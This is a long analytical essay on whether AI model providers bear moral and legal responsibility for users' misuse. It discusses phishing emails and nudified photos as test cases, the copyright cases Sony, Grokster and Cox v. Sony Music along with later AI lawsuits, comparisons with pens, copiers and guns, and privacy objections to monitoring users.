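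Because a chatbot also converses, Tone compares its output to advice from a stranger. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a man who taunted a visitor into jumping into a trench full of water was not liable for the visitor's drowning. Tone would protect any output that the law would protect if it appeared in a book or came from a stranger.

Tone concedes that some cases are harder. Courts do not protect a stranger who coaches someone through a particular bank robbery, and one court let a lawsuit proceed over a detailed manual for contract killers. But the developer of a general model has less reason to foresee a given crime than the publisher of a guide to committing it. Repeated warnings to the developer might make the harm foreseeable, though Tone thinks the free-speech objection to imposing a duty would remain. He largely leaves it to ordinary tort law to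 deal with AI agents that act in the world, for instance by breaking into other companies' computers.

The argument is strong for information that a user reads and then acts on. The mushroom pickers and the man at the trench came to harm through their own decisions. The argument is weaker for this report's two test cases because it relies on the reader's judgment, and in those cases the person harmed is not the user who asked. The colleague in the photograph is given no idea to weigh or reject, and the image harms her without anyone following advice. The bank's customers do read the email, but the sender has lied to them about who wrote it.

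The chilling effect also depends on how vague the liability is. Ramakrishnan's worry about excessive refusals applies to a developer that might owe damages for any harmful answer. A developer that must not produce a specific kind of image has much less reason to avoid other subjects, although it may still block some lawful pictures. The First Amendment restrains the government, so Tone's argument does not show that a company acts wrongly by choosing to build in a filter.

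### Lawful uses, free choices and good intentions

Grimmelmann and Widder, in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, ask why a technology's other uses should override the fact that some of its uses are harmful. One answer is that lawful uses count against a restriction to the extent that it would prevent them. They are a strong reason not to ban image models, but almost no reason to let those models generate nude images from photographs of strangers.

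American courts have sometimes looked at a single feature in this way. Hyperdimensional, Ball's newsletter, mentions Snap, whose messaging app has many innocent uses. The app also had a filter that showed how fast the user was travelling, and after serious car crashes, courts allowed claims that the filter was a defective design.

The user's free choice does less to excuse the maker than it first appears. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, imagines Stringer, who wants Mouzone dead. Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the lover of Omar, a violent robber who thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, expecting an 80% chance that Omar will kill Mouzone, and Omar freely does so. Anglo-American criminal law would not hold Stringer liable for the murder, because under its "autonomy doctrine" Omar's free act breaks the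 moral connection between Stringer and the death. Blomberg argues that Stringer is morally just as blameworthy as if he had fired a gun with the same chance of killing. Omar is also fully to blame, and blaming one man does not reduce the other's blame, so a provider's duty to take care would not excuse the thief.

Unlike Stringer, who intends the death, a provider does not intend the fraud. This reduces the provider's blame but does not necessarily remove it. Blomberg finds it plausible that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's wrong is responsible for it, though less than fully blameworthy. A provider that does not intend the fraud is not complicit in it, but can still be careless, like a driver who reads a text message at the wheel without intending any harm.

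A provider also has a very large number of users. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* argues that when a product is widely available, some people will certainly misuse it however severely the law punishes them, so only the product's design can prevent the harm.

But predictability alone cannot create a duty, because the power company can also predict that criminals will use electricity. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) discusses a theory by the philosopher Luciano Floridi that assigns full responsibility by default to everyone who helped cause a morally significant outcome, whatever they intended. By default, this would include the power company, so the theory needs a further test, such as whether the contributor could have prevented the harm with reasonable effort. In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and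 Danks (2024) take a similar approach to civilian AI that armies adopt. They argue that such uses are reasonably foreseeable, and that developers may reduce their moral responsibility through testing, watermarks in the model's weights, and monitoring. On this view, a provider must make a reasonable effort to prevent harm but need not guarantee success.

Providers' terms of service do not settle who is responsible either. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) observes that the terms make the user responsible for lawful use. But an injured bystander such as the colleague never agreed to bear the risk and, as a reader pointed out in reply to Ball's newsletter, has no contract with the company.

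### Pens, photocopiers, image editors, cars and guns

The remaining premise is that nobody expects the makers of comparable products to prevent misuse. Whether it is true depends on the product.

| Product | Does the maker keep control after sale? | Does the product perform the harmful act? | Must it have safety features against misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | No | No, the writer composes every word | No |
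| Photocopier | Usually not | It makes the copy, from an original that the user supplies | Generally not, but many colour copiers refuse banknotes |
| Image editor on the user's computer | Little | Partly, as the user directs each step | Generally not, but Photoshop blocks banknotes |
| Car | Increasingly, through software updates | It supplies the force, and the driver steers | Yes, some |
| Gun | No | It fires the shot, and the user aims | Few rules on design, more on who may buy |
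| Hosted AI model | Yes, at every request | It composes the text or image | In dispute |

Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026) reported that an X user known as DogeDesigner compared Grok to a pen, in a post that drew a response from Elon Musk, the head of xAI. A pen leaves all the work to the writer, so a thief who writes bad English will forge a badly written letter from a bank. The Algorithmic Bridge made a similar point about a comparison between Microsoft's Bing chatbot and a text editor, arguing that a language model, unlike Word, can produce human-sounding misinformation at scale.

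The photocopier is a better match, because the machine makes the forgery. But it is an awkward example for anyone who holds the strong conclusion, because many colour copiers detect a pattern on banknotes and refuse to copy them. Adobe added a similar check to Photoshop in the early 2000s. Manufacturers added these checks voluntarily, in cooperation with central banks. The products that people cite as neutral tools therefore contain a stateless filter that honest users rarely notice. The filter works well because central banks print the pattern for machines to detect, whereas a phishing email carries no such mark.

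An image editor is the closest comparison for the photograph. A skilled person could always use Photoshop to forge a nude picture of a colleague, but it took time and practice, so few people did. The user of an editor has to direct each change, whereas the user of a model only describes the picture and the model makes it. The comparison fails altogether when an editor includes a generative feature that runs on the maker's servers, because the maker is then a model provider.

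The law requires cars to have safety features. Bearing Arms' *Gun Companies Aren't Responsible for Criminal Misuse of Their Products* (2024) quotes an opponent who points out that Congress legislated after Ralph Nader's 1965 book on the car industry, and that cars became much safer. A defender of the strong conclusion can reply that seat belts protect people in accidents and have nothing to do with crime, but some rules do address knowing misuse. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include a system that warns a speeding driver or slows the car, although the driver can override it. No legislature requires car makers to stop criminals from using their cars as getaway vehicles. Car makers therefore have to prevent some misuse but not all of it, as the weak conclusion allows.

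The strong conclusion has its best support in the case of guns, at least in the United States, where a statute shields manufacturers from many lawsuits over criminal misuse. *Bearing Arms* defends that position by arguing that the criminal is at fault. The slogan that guns don't kill people adds little, since, as a Santa Clara University essay notes, nobody claims that a gun kills by itself. Congress chose to create the legal shield, and its existence does not prove that gun makers have no moral duty. The shield is also incomplete. The op-ed that *Bearing Arms* disputes concerns a Glock pistol that criminals easily convert into an illegal automatic weapon firing up to 1,200 bullets a minute. In 2025 California passed a law barring dealers from selling pistols that are so easy to convert. Lawmakers there treated a design that makes a particular misuse easy as the maker's responsibility.

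### A service that composes the output

The main objection to all these comparisons rests on two facts of unequal importance. The provider keeps a hosted model and runs it on its own machines for every request, rather than selling it, and the model composes the harmful output.

Continuing control over a service is not enough to create a duty. A phone company runs a continuing service and can cut off a customer, yet Ball is right that the victims of telephone fraud cannot sue it. Lyons (2026), in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, welcomes a Supreme Court ruling that protects internet services from one kind of copyright claim even where they could monitor their customers. A phone company carries words the fraudster chose, and would have to listen to calls to find the fraud. But a model provider's equipment has already processed the request and made the image,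 so checking the image requires no new intrusion.

Uthmeier made the point about composition when he said that "if that bot were a person," it would face a murder charge, according to *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT maker OpenAI* (Gold, 2026). The reply is that ChatGPT is not a person and answered only what the user asked. Criminal law traditionally targets a technology's operator, as Just Security notes, although generative AI strains that approach because its outputs can differ from what its creator intended.

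The reply is correct that the user starts the process, since no model would have produced the colleague's image if the user had not asked. But a human forger also works only on instruction, and we don't excuse him for it. A model cannot share the blame as a forger does, so responsibility falls on people, including those who decided how the model responds to such requests. Unlike a pen maker, a provider chooses through refusal training which instructions its product will follow. A company whose model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent therefore cannot claim that the model merely obeys its users.

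Still, the provider chooses in advance for everyone, without learning what a particular customer intends. A general rule is enough to stop the photograph, so the service objection defeats the strong conclusion in that case. But a provider that writes the email for an unknown user can fairly say that it had no good way to tell what the user intended.

Only half of the objection applies to an open-weight model. The model still composes the output, but after publishing it, the developer has no more control over its use than a pen maker has over a pen.

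Ball himself does not hold the strong conclusion. He lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks that only a frontier developer can take primary responsibility for. He would give companies immunity from lawsuits over user misuse only if a government-licensed private body certified that they met its safety standards and audited them every year. A company that behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence would lose the immunity. He also notes that many of the industries he compares AI to are among the most heavily regulated in America.

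### When the provider learns of a particular misuse

Uthmeier said his investigators would ask "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", as Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reported. The argument so far has mostly been about design, but what people knew changes it considerably, even apart from the law.

Suppose a bank complains to the provider, and an employee confirms that one customer is using the model to write phishing emails in the bank's name. The provider can no longer claim that it couldn't tell the thief from an honest marketer, and it can stop this customer without taking anything away from the others. If it carries on as before, it knowingly helps the thief, even though the thief acts freely and the provider does not want the fraud to succeed. The Business Ethics Blog (2009) reaches the same judgement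 about gun dealers who sold military-grade weapons to people known to be supplying Mexican cartels. Another person's choice to do harm excuses a supplier very little once that choice is fully predictable.

The provider can refuse a customer's next request, whereas a pen maker cannot take back a pen already sold to a forger. A provider that learns of misuse therefore ought to stop helping that customer. How fast and how firmly it should act depends on how strong the evidence is and how serious the harm is. A customer who may only be running phishing drills deserves a chance to explain before losing the account. Whether the provider must also warn the bank's customers or call the police is a separate question, because intervening against a wrongdoer demands more than no longer helping them.

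A duty that begins when a company learns of misuse gives it a reason not to find out, as the threat of lawsuits does. A provider that ignores complaints, or deletes evidence so that nobody will read it, has a much weaker excuse than one that never saw any sign of trouble. But a duty to act on complaints does not by itself imply a duty to search every customer's conversations for wrongdoing, which would intrude on all the customers who have done nothing wrong.

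## How courts have treated the dual-use defence

American courts have considered the dual-use defence most often in copyright suits against companies that supply video recorders, file-sharing programs and internet connections, over copying by the public. The person who makes the copy is the direct infringer, but the company that supplied the means may also be liable, as a contributory infringer. The company usually replies that its product has many lawful uses. In March 2026 the Supreme Court strengthened that defence, even for a company that knows which accounts people use to break the law. Meta cited the decision in its own defence the same day.

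### The video recorder and the file-sharing programs

Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder, because buyers were recording the studios' television programmes without permission. They argued that Sony contributed to the infringement by selling the machine. The Supreme Court decided *Sony v. Universal* for Sony in 1984, by five votes to four. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, recounts that the justices had first voted five to four against Sony, before Justice O'Connor reconsidered.

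The Court held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". It took this rule from patent law, which does not let a patent owner control the sale of an ordinary article just because some buyers could use it to infringe. If Universal had won, it could have decided whether anyone could buy a video recorder, including people who only wanted to record football. The Court wanted copyright protection to be effective without giving the studios power over trade that had nothing to do with their films.

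The Betamax had two such uses. One was recording broadcasts whose owners did not object, including those of the major sports leagues and Fred Rogers, a children's television host. The other was recording a programme to watch it later, which the Court held was fair use, meaning lawful copying without permission. Justice Breyer later estimated that owners had authorised about 9% of recordings, so the lawful share did not have to be large. Sony also had no dealings with buyers after the sale, so it could not have stopped any particular recording.

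Napster, a music-sharing service, kept a central index of the song files on its users' computers, though not the songs themselves. In 2001 a federal appeals court found Napster probably liable, because it could search the index for pirated songs and bar the users who shared them. Napster shut down when it could not comply with the court's order. Two successors, Grokster and StreamCast, distributed programs that had no central index, so neither company could control how people used them. The same appeals court ruled in their favour, relying on *Sony*.

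In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It explained that *Sony* only stops a court from inferring bad intent from the design or sale of a product with substantial lawful uses. If other evidence shows that a company distributed a product and deliberately encouraged people to infringe with it, the company is liable for what they copy, despite the product's lawful uses. Lawyers call this inducement. Liability rests on the company's fault, an idea the Court had already applied in 1911, when it held a film company liable for unlicensed showings of *Ben Hur* because it had advertised its reels to theatres for that purpose.

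Grokster and StreamCast had courted former Napster users, and their advertising revenue grew as more people used the software. Neither had tried to develop a filter. The Court counted the missing filters as evidence of intent, but added in a footnote that a failure to prevent infringement would not be enough without other evidence of intent. Under *Grokster*, a company does not have to build in controls, but the lack of them can help prove intent.

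### Cox v. Sony Music

The next case concerned a company that knew far more about its customers' infringement. In 2013 and 2014, Sony's music business and other record companies sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying an internet address on its network that someone was using to share pirated music. Cox had a thirteen-strike policy that began with polite requests and ended with closing the account. In those two years it cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. In *The Supreme Court Clarifies Intent is the Touchstone for Contributory Copyright Liability*, Beach, Getzelman and Webb mention an internal email with the message "F*** the DMCA", meaning the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which deals with online piracy.

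Cox had traced repeat infringement to particular accounts and kept serving them because it did not want to lose the revenue. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, slightly under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. An appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount but upheld the finding of contributory liability under the test lower courts had used since 1971, which made a company liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

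On 25 March 2026 all nine justices agreed that Cox was not contributorily liable. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is contributorily liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider either induced the infringement or tailored the service to it. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it does not prove intent. Cox's internet service has lawful uses, and Cox had not promoted piracy but had discouraged it with warnings, suspensions and some terminations.

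The majority's reasoning is mostly about who should make the rule. The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and Congress usually says so when it wants such liability, so the Court declined to go beyond its own precedents. Ochoa complains that the majority asserts this limit without defending it and ignores the difference between a product and a service. Sony could not know which buyers would infringe, whereas a service provider deals with its customers continuously and can learn which of them do. He would have asked whether a provider that learns a customer is infringing must end the relationship.

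The decision therefore does little to answer the moral argument that a provider should stop helping a customer it knows to be a thief. It is also hard to generalise from, because Cox's only real sanction was to cut off a whole household's internet, which Ochoa himself considers out of proportion to pirating songs. An AI provider, by contrast, can refuse to make a single picture without cutting off the rest of the service.

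### Why Justice Sotomayor still found for Cox

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but not with limiting liability to two theories. She would have kept aiding and abetting, a common-law doctrine that makes a person liable if they help someone commit a wrong and intend the wrong to succeed. A court can sometimes infer that intention if the helper knew that the harm was substantially certain to follow and went ahead anyway.

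She did not think Cox knew enough about who was infringing to have intended to help them. From three notices about one family home, the company could infer that someone would almost certainly infringe again over that connection, but not whether that person was a parent, a teenager or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Cox also sold connections to universities, hospitals and smaller internet companies with thousands of users.

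This reasoning is less reassuring for an AI provider. Beach and colleagues expect copyright owners to argue that AI companies can see their users' prompts more easily than an internet provider can see what its subscribers do. An AI provider that had linked forty phishing messages to one account would know what the user had asked for and what the model had written, even if several people shared the password. Under the concurrence, monitoring could therefore give a company the knowledge that makes it liable. But seven justices rejected that approach for copyright, and lower courts must follow their rule.

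Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* notes that Sotomayor drew on two earlier decisions about aiding and abetting outside copyright. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman sued social media companies for letting the group use their services. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government accused American gun makers of assisting illegal sales to traffickers. The Court unanimously rejected both claims. It required some culpable participation in the wrong, and neither set of plaintiffs had linked a company to a particular crime that it knowingly helped. The two cases protect a provider that knows only that some of its customers are criminals, but they are much weaker support for one that knows about a specific fraud and keeps writing emails for it.

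### AI companies after Cox

AI companies have tried to use *Cox* in several lawsuits, but few court decisions concern what users make with a model. The rulings listed here came at the pleading stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim.

| Case | What happened after *Cox* | Status | Does it concern users' AI outputs? |
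|---|---|---|---|
| *Disney v. MiniMax* | Direct and contributory claims survived, 22 May 2026 | Ruling | Yes |
| *Nazemian v. NVIDIA* | Contributory claim survived, 5 May 2026 | Ruling | No, customers' training data |
| *Strike 3 v. Meta* | All claims survived, 11 June 2026 | Ruling | No, Meta's own downloading |
| *New York Times v. OpenAI* | The newspaper dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI | Withdrawal | Yes |
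| *Concord v. Anthropic* | Music publishers dropped their contributory and vicarious claims | Withdrawal | Yes |
| *Disney v. Midjourney* | Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim, July 2026 | Filings | Yes |

MiniMax, a Chinese company, runs Hailuo AI, which makes images and short videos from written descriptions. Its co-defendant Nanonoble argued under *Cox* that it had neither tailored the service to infringement nor induced any, according to AI Law Wiki's *Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026). The judge disagreed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the companies had marketed Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", used the studios' characters in advertisements and paid Instagram users to promote it with more of those characters. Offit Kurman adds that MiniMax sponsored tutorials on making clips such as "Spider-Man and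 Supergirl kissing in the park." This is the kind of inducement condemned in *Grokster*, so the judge did not need to decide whether the provider of a general image generator would be liable without the advertising.

The case against Midjourney, an American image generator, may be a better test. Midjourney said in its 2025 answer to the studios' complaint that it could not actively police tens of millions of users and relied on notices from copyright owners (Bloomberg Government, *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*). In a July 2026 motion, it argues that the contributory claim must fail after *Cox* because nothing shows that it encouraged users to produce copyrighted material (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*, 2026). The studios replied that their complaints are "replete with allegations" of intent and that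 the motion does not address their separate claim of vicarious liability (MLex, *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney*, 2026). In late September the two sides were still arranging how Midjourney would hand over its training data.

Other copyright owners have given up similar claims. In April 2025 a federal judge in New York let the *New York Times* pursue OpenAI and Microsoft for contributory infringement, partly because they, unlike Sony, had a continuing relationship with their users. McKool Smith reports that after *Cox*, OpenAI asked for judgment on the claim against it and the newspaper dropped that claim. The newspaper kept its claim against Microsoft, but on the theory that Microsoft had induced OpenAI to infringe and supplied the tools.

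Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) records that a judge dismissed an early version of the music publishers' claim against Anthropic, with permission to amend it, because the publishers had pointed only to unidentified users who might ask Claude for lyrics. The publishers amended the claim, then abandoned it after *Cox*. McKool Smith thinks *Cox* probably explains why. A withdrawal sets no precedent, but two well-funded plaintiffs evidently decided that these claims were no longer worth pursuing.

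The NVIDIA case concerns a toolkit that companies use to build language models. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), the writers who sued targeted only a few scripts in the toolkit, which allegedly did nothing except download and prepare a dataset containing pirated books. The judge found it plausible that these scripts had no lawful use, even if the rest of the toolkit had many. If other courts also examine single features, a company could not defend a button that undresses people in photographs by pointing out that its app also removes red-eye. But a general image model's ordinary edit box, which will attempt whatever the user types, would still have substantial lawful uses.

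Meta's cases involve its own conduct. Strike 3, which owns adult films, alleges that Meta used the file-sharing protocol BitTorrent to obtain thousands of them to train AI. In its *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that merely giving employees access to servers and networks would not make Meta liable under *Cox*. The claim survived because Meta had allegedly built an algorithm and a set of private cloud systems for torrenting. The case concerns an employer's liability for its employees, which differs greatly from a provider's liability for strangers' requests, so it offers little guidance on misuse by the public.

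Lawyers disagree over how far *Cox* extends. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) groups AI platforms with internet access and video recorders as tools with substantial lawful uses. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, reads the decision as covering only internet providers that do not copy, distribute or host the infringing material, and do not control or induce the infringement. *Cox ruling in US clouds contributory infringement claims against AI companies* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) quotes the law professor Zvi Rosen, who had supported the record companies and considers contributory claims weaker but still possible. The majority wrote of "the provider of a service" without limiting its rule to internet access, which favours the broad reading. But AI models differ from Cox's service because they produce the picture themselves,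 while Cox never produced a copy of a song.

### When the provider makes the copy itself

Copyright owners can avoid the dual-use defence by alleging direct infringement. *Sony*, *Grokster* and *Cox* all concern when a company is liable for somebody else's infringement. If the company made the unlawful copy itself, its other customers' lawful uses do not excuse it, just as a print shop's lawful jobs would not excuse it for printing pirated novels. Direct infringement does not require knowledge or intent, so a company can't avoid liability by showing that it never wanted anyone to infringe.

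Disney and Universal make this claim against Midjourney, arguing that Midjourney itself reproduces, displays and distributes their characters, for instance when a user types "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie" (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*). In the MiniMax case, the studios alleged that the videos often contained costumes, backgrounds and other details that the user had not requested. The judge found it plausible that Hailuo readily produces infringing images when prompted, and let the direct claim proceed.

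Providers have a serious argument about causation, which a plaintiff must also prove. The owner of a photocopier does not infringe merely because a customer copies a book on it. A provider can likewise argue that the user who typed "Chewbacca" caused the picture and that its machine responded automatically. But the photocopier's customer brings the original, while Midjourney's user types only a few words and the model supplies Chewbacca's face. The user's choice and the model's contribution are both necessary, and courts will have to decide which counts as making the copy. The MiniMax ruling shows only that the studios' version is plausible enough for the case to proceed.

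MiniMax has also tried to shift responsibility by contract. It argues in a counterclaim that the studios' lawyers accepted its terms of use by testing Hailuo before suing, and that those terms require Disney to cover MiniMax's losses. McKool Smith had not seen this argument in any other AI copyright case. If it succeeded, anyone who tested whether a service permitted misuse might have to cover the provider's losses.

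### Does the law reward control or penalise it?

A misuse policy helps a company show that it did not induce infringement, even if the policy achieves little. An appeals court had earlier found that Cox did not reasonably carry out its policy against repeat infringers. Cox therefore lost a safe harbour under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that shields companies from liability if they take specified precautions. Yet the Supreme Court treated Cox's warnings, suspensions and terminations as evidence that it had discouraged piracy.

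A company that does nothing about infringement may be worse off than one that makes some effort. A photographer sent Twitter, now X, more than 100 notices about images on its service, and Twitter allegedly ignored them. Six days after *Cox*, a federal judge in California let the photographer's claim continue in *Grecco v. Twitter* because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. That ruling is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statement that a failure to act is not enough for liability, and a higher court may not accept the distinction. If the ruling stands, the safest course for a company is to have some policy against infringement and respond to specific complaints, though neither decision requires the policy to work well.

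A company's ability to control its users can count against it under vicarious liability, which the Supreme Court did not address in *Cox*. The doctrine began with employers' responsibility for their employees. In copyright, it applies to anyone who has the right and ability to supervise the infringement and a direct financial interest in it, even if they don't know about it. A provider that hosts a model can filter requests and close accounts, and its terms of service usually reserve the right to do so. Napster's control over its index and users counted against it in the same way.

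The financial element is harder to prove. The appeals court held that Cox was not vicariously liable because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they pirated music. Many AI companies also charge a flat subscription fee. But some courts require a plaintiff to show only that the infringing material draws customers. People may well pay for an image generator partly because it can put them in a scene with Spider-Man, and a free version that does so could also attract subscribers.

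The developer best placed to use the dual-use defence is therefore one that publishes an open-weight model and has no further dealings with its users. Like Sony, it cannot supervise how they use its product. It would lose the defence if it advertised the model for infringement, but not merely because it kept no way to stop misuse. A hosted provider that used filters and account bans could face a claim that its open-weight rival would avoid. This gives developers a reason to design products that leave them with less control, as Grokster and StreamCast did in response to Napster's defeat.

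This incentive is probably weak for large providers. Most of them earn money by running models on their own machines, and giving that up to avoid a copyright claim would cost far more than the claim. Vicarious liability also gives a company that can stop infringement a reason to do so. The incentive matters mainly for a developer that has yet to choose between the two designs. A court could weaken it by asking whether the developer had rejected a reasonable safeguard, as in the product-defect test that Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues favour. Under that test, a developer could not excuse a missing precaution on the grounds that its own design made the precaution impossible. Under *Cox*, courts cannot take that approach to contributory copyright liability unless Congress changes the statute.

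### What the copyright cases leave open

Even within intellectual property, *Cox* may not be the general rule. In *Inwood v. Ives*, a 1982 trademark case, the Supreme Court said a company is liable if it keeps supplying its product to someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. Ochoa points out that, apart from the words "has reason to know", this is virtually the standard the Court disapproved in *Cox*. He expects defendants to argue that *Cox* changed trademark law too. Until a court agrees, a provider that ignored a bank's complaint about emails bearing the bank's logo might be more likely to be held liable to the bank than to a film studio over a picture of Chewbacca.

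Suits over Grok's sexualised images or over violence by chatbot users involve different law, including claims of defective design and possibly a Section 230 defence. A court hearing one may find the reasoning in *Taamneh* or *Cox* persuasive, but the copyright rule in *Cox* does not bind it. Both decisions also concern liability for a wrong that has already happened, whereas a legislature can require companies to build in a safeguard beforehand and make its absence unlawful in itself. The First Amendment may limit such a statute, but *Cox* does not, since the majority reasoned mainly that Congress should decide when one person is liable for another's infringement.

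Congress has already struck one such bargain. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects services that host users' material if they remove infringing items promptly after a notice and have a policy for terminating repeat infringers. Justice Sotomayor warned that *Cox* "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence", because a company that is unlikely to be liable has less reason to meet these conditions. Ochoa thinks hosting services will keep meeting them, since they still face direct and vicarious claims. The Act fits AI less well because Congress wrote it for material that users post, whereas an AI model generates its own output. But a service can keep the Act's protection without monitoring its users or looking for infringement, which shows that a legislature can ask companies to act against known misuse without asking them to watch everyone.

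## The objection that controls would require surveillance

Critics of built-in controls fear that a duty to stop phishing requests would make chatbot providers search their users' conversations. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act can spare services from monitoring because copyright owners search for infringing copies and send notices. Banks can't do the same for phishing, because no one outside the provider sees a thief ask a chatbot for an email that imitates a bank's, and the bank can complain only after the email has been sent.

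Objectors argue that the wording of an email doesn't reveal the intent behind it. A provider with a duty to prevent fraud therefore has to read the request, link it to others from the same account and keep old conversations. Banned users can open new accounts, so the provider also wants to know who its users are. Supporters of controls propose parts of this themselves. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, suggests monitoring outputs to flag users who consistently produce inappropriate content, then adjusting their access.

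The next premise is that people tell chatbots things they tell no one else. *AI Chatbot Companies Should Protect Your Conversations From Bulk Surveillance* (2025), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, gives examples such as "how to get abortion pills" and "how to escape an abusive relationship". EFF adds that when a company stores a lot of data about its users, the police and private litigants will eventually ask for it. The conclusion is that a duty to prevent misuse would create a system of private surveillance that the state could use. This argument is much more persuasive for the email than for the photograph, because a provider can refuse to edit the photograph without knowing who asked.

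### Three different claims

Critics use "surveillance" to make several claims that need different evidence. The broadest is that every control is surveillance, even a filter that checks one image and keeps no record of it. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to test this claim. It uses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from. The theory describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information, and the condition under which it is shared, such as confidentiality.

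A stateless filter shows the request to no additional person and keeps no record of it. It does change the purpose of processing the request, because software now checks it for risk as well as answering it. Cheon and colleagues think this change needs justifying, but they accept automated detection and staff review to prevent abuse if the company discloses the scope and standards of both. They set much stricter conditions for passing a conversation to the state. Calling every control surveillance obscures these differences. It would also make the model's own processing of a request surveillance, so everyone who used a hosted chatbot would be under surveillance.

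A more careful claim is that effective controls require surveillance. Whether this is true can depend on the harm, so nobody can settle it for AI in general. The claim is plausible for phishing and for any plan that a user spreads over many innocent-looking questions.

Other critics accept a narrow control but predict that the law will widen it. Their worry applies even to the image filter, since a company that can block a picture could also report the person who requested it. The best evidence for this political prediction comes from older technologies.

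### Scanning people's own devices

In August 2021 Apple proposed that iPhones check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would compute a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that changes little when a picture is slightly altered, and compare it with a list derived from images that child-protection organisations had collected. Some governments wanted this kind of check, called client-side scanning, because it can examine a message before the phone encrypts it, whereas end-to-end encryption prevents a messaging company from reading what its users send.

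Fourteen computer scientists and security experts argued against the whole approach in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They called it "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed", because it searches everyone without a warrant or suspicion. They also doubted that it would stay limited to its original purpose. Once the scanner is on every phone, extending it to political images takes only a new list, and extending it to text takes a software update. Outsiders can't easily check the list, because the original images are illegal to possess.

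Abelson and colleagues' clearest example of a scanner with a second purpose is Green Dam, software that the Chinese government required on new computers from 2009. Its promoters called it a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. China's government faces few legal constraints, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen in a democracy. However, Abelson and colleagues noted that the European Union was already discussing scans for terrorism and organised crime as well as child abuse. Apple postponed its plan to scan users' photos for child abuse images after researchers published attacks on its hashing method, and abandoned it in 2022.

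This precedent may not fully apply to chatbots, because part of the case against Apple concerned security. Scanning software on a phone gives hackers, corrupt officials and abusive partners something new to exploit, whereas a company that hosts a model already has users' messages on its own machines. Abelson and colleagues also distinguished scans of private files from scans of material that people upload to share with others.

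On that distinction, a chatbot conversation looks more like a private file, because the user doesn't write it for other people to read. Abelson and colleagues would treat a system meant as a private space like a personal device, whatever technology it uses. Their warning about a list that can grow unseen also applies to a provider's classifier. But they did not oppose all automatic checks, and they cited the banknote detectors in scanners and copiers as an example of limiting a surveillance system to one purpose. A filter against nudification could meet that standard if it blocked the image without reporting anyone.

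### What users could lose

The most common complaint about monitoring is that people censor themselves when they think someone is reading. EFF expects users to avoid chatbots for learning, expression and seeking help if their privacy is not protected, but gives no figures. Hundreds of millions of people already confide in chatbots, although the large companies say they monitor for misuse. This suggests that monitoring doesn't drive most users away, but it doesn't show how many of them avoid sensitive questions, such as those about abortion pills.

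Monitoring can also put innocent people under suspicion. Abelson and colleagues describe a list of some 5,000 words, including slang for drugs and guns, that Europol, the EU's police agency, used to search messages. They warned that searching everyone's phone with such a list would flag hunters, gun collectors and writers. Malicious people can also exploit automatic reporting. Some already send child-abuse images to journalists and then report them for having the images. A chatbot user who pastes in a stranger's document could be framed in a similar way if the provider's software treated the document as the user's own words.

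The data can also be used for purposes that nobody had in mind at the start. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) describes how a federal court ordered OpenAI in December 2025 to give its opponents in a copyright case 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Within three months the demand had grown to more than 100 million, mostly from people with no connection to the lawsuit. The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) reports that, in another case, a federal judge ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover a man's conversations with Claude, even though he had used them to prepare to talk to his lawyers.

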